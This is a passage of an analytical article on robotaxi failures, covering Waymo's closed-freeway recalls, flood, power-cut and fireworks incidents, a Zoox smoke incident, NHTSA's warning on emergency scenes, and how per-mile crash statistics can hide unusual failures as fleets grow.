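| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned freeway works in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Limits on freeway driving until it had improved how cars learn of and respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into freeway works in the San Francisco Bay Area | New limits, a recall of 3,871 vehicles, and new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | An update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
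| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | A second recall and no freeway trips |

After the Phoenix cases, Waymo had a month to prepare its cars for closed freeways, but the next failure looked different. The cars in Phoenix had missed signs at the ramps, while those in the Bay Area drove between cones that marked a closed lane. In simulation, the models that failed at altered construction sites had relied on a single cue. Waymo's cars may have a similar weakness, but the recall report isn't detailed enough to confirm it.

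The second cause given in the report is that some cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, and so drove into the roadworks. This resembles the school-bus defect, in which the cars prioritized clearing the way for the bus over waiting for it. Training on more pictures of cones would not help a car that sees the cones and drives between them to avoid another hazard.

The June software addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway service on 25 June, and by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. This is the clearest case here of a known failure returning after a correction, although nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars handled properly in between. AutoSpies reports that California's DMV has since barred Waymo from the state's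 freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

All seven Bay Area entries happened on the same day. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, whereas one human driver misreading a row of cones doesn't cause the next driver to misread it. The seven entries are therefore closer to one repeated failure than to seven independent ones. Because the cars share software, a correction that works also reaches all of them.

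Waymo recalled the same fleet of 4,488 vehicles on the same day in November for a different fault. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo stopped on 8 May when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit another vehicle. It had recognised the hand signal correctly but apparently did not keep obeying it once it could no longer detect the officer.

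### Water and smoke

Waymo's flood recall concerned an empty car that drove into floodwater in Texas in April. The car had detected that the water might be too deep, but it only slowed down. An alarm for unfamiliar scenes would have added little, because the car had already detected the possible danger and responded wrongly. Flooded streets were also not new to Waymo, which had already simulated one.

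On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as an interim remedy, with a final one still in development in May. Avoiding these roads is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't improve how the cars handle floods, so if they have no further trouble with deep water, it may only be because they encounter it less often.

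Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a case closer to a first encounter. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty cars in Las Vegas met heavy smoke that hid a burning building or vehicle and the emergency crews around it. Nobody had put out cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it out. Zoox searched for similar events in its fleet and found no others, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

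The company sent new software to all 105 affected cars on 15 July, less than four weeks later. It said the update improved an existing ability to detect smoke, so its engineers had anticipated smoke, though perhaps not a fire scene hidden behind it.

It will take much longer to find out whether the correction works. If the fleet would average one such event a year without it, the chance of having none between mid-July and early December would be about 68 per cent even if the correction did nothing. Going that long without an event would therefore be weak evidence that it works.

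### Known problems in large numbers

Waymo's cars had already encountered broken traffic lights when the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo (2023) had described such failures at major San Francisco junctions during the previous winter's storms as a useful lesson. By the time of the power cut, the cars had a set procedure for dark signals, which included occasional requests for remote confirmation.

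This works for one junction but can fail when hundreds of junctions lose power together. Suppose 20 remote assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 60 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute and reaches 600 cars after half an hour. The next car to ask will wait 15 minutes for an answer, probably in the middle of a junction, so the fleet can block the city even if each car follows its procedure correctly.

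According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, after the power cut began, Waymo had to suspend its service, staff retrieved at least 63 cars by hand, and one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. Waymo then announced a software update for the whole fleet, but only another large power cut will properly test it. A recording of a single dark junction could not have revealed the problem.

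On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars in San Francisco had both familiar and unfamiliar problems. More than 100,000 people had gathered on the waterfront for the fireworks. When they tried to leave, Waymo's cars blocked junctions, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) adds that dozens of cars stalled and several ran out of charge.

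The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes such problems to new and unexpected situations for which the cars have no prepared response. That seems right for a lit firework in the lane, which may have had few precedents in the fleet's data, but it explains the evening's other problems poorly. The date of the fireworks is known years in advance, large crowds always leave slowly, and a car can run out of charge in any long traffic jam. Sending fewer cars to the waterfront, with fuller batteries, would have prevented many of these problems without any change to the driving model.

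### "Not rare or extreme"

Four days later, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Morrison rejected the usual explanation, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" The agency planned to meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

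The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as its obvious target. Waymo declined to comment. NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the issue. CNA's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* reports that a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning block of flats in late May.

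Emergency scenes can be rare for one driver but common for a large fleet. Suppose a car comes across one every 20,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would see one about every 20 months. A fleet that drives 380,000 miles a day would meet 19 a day and have thousands of recordings within a year, so a lack of examples would hardly explain its failures in these scenes.

Morrison's argument is strong for ordinary emergency scenes, with parked fire engines and flashing lights. But emergency scenes vary a lot. The smoke in Las Vegas hid the things that would have identified the scene, and Zoox had no earlier case like it. A company can reasonably be expected to prepare for emergency scenes in general, but its cars will still sometimes encounter one unlike any in its records.

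### Fewer crashes, more odd failures

Waymo answers criticism of such incidents by pointing to its crash record. BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer* quotes the company's claim that, over 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer airbag deployments. By the summer of 2026, Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles and, as Entrepreneur reports, was claiming 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes.

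A comparison like this divides crashes by miles driven, for both the fleet and human drivers. The human figure has to come from similar streets, because crash rates differ between city centres, suburbs and freeways. Serious injuries are a better measure than minor damage, since people often don't report a scraped bumper.

The number of serious crashes is small, but a 90 per cent reduction is too large to be luck. If human drivers would have had 40 serious-injury crashes over the same distance and the fleet had four, the true reduction, allowing for chance, would lie between about 74 and 97 per cent. The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about two deaths in 200 million miles, and an equally dangerous fleet would have roughly an 11 per cent chance of causing none.

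A fleet can have few crashes and still fail in strange ways, because avoiding common crashes and handling unusual situations depend largely on different abilities. Many serious crashes happen because someone is drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. A computer does none of these things, and it reacts quickly. On 23 January 2026, a girl ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Blad, the company says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

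That estimate assumes the human would have been driving at the same speed. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a crossing guard and a group of children, and NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo should have. Still, fast braking helps no matter who runs into the road or why, so it covers many situations that nobody has recorded. But knowing when to wait for a school bus, or what an officer who has disappeared behind a lorry wants, requires understanding the rules and the people involved.

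Crash rates also leave out most of the failures described here. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash, and neither does holding up an ambulance, although the delay may harm the patient. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that concluded robotaxis may reduce many of the risks that human drivers cause while adding others, such as disruption to emergency services.

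Odd failures become more visible as a fleet grows. Waymo's fleet has grown fivefold, to nearly 4,000 cars. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen if a fleet's mileage also grew fivefold while its rate of odd failures halved.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven in a year | 20 million | 100 million |
| Serious crashes expected from human drivers | 6 | 30 |
| Serious crashes by the fleet | 0.6 | 3 |
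| Odd failures per million miles | 2 | 1 |
| Odd failures in the year | 40 | 100 |

The cars now fail less often per mile, and the fleet remains ten times safer than human drivers by this measure, but newspapers have two and a half times as many strange incidents to report. Some of these will be new kinds of incident, because a fleet that drives further encounters rarer events. Claims Journal has reported plans for a fleet of 20,000 cars. If each car drove as much as it does now, the failure rate would have to fall by about 80 per cent to keep the number of incidents steady.

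A rate per mile corrects for growth, but it can mislead because it also depends on how often the cars meet a given situation. If Waymo's cars stay off the freeways, they will enter fewer closed freeway lanes per mile even if they are no better at recognising them. School-bus violations per mile will fall every summer when schools close. For a specific failure, the better measure is the share of encounters that went wrong, which requires the company to count the successful ones too. Those happen every day, but recall reports and news stories describe only the failures.
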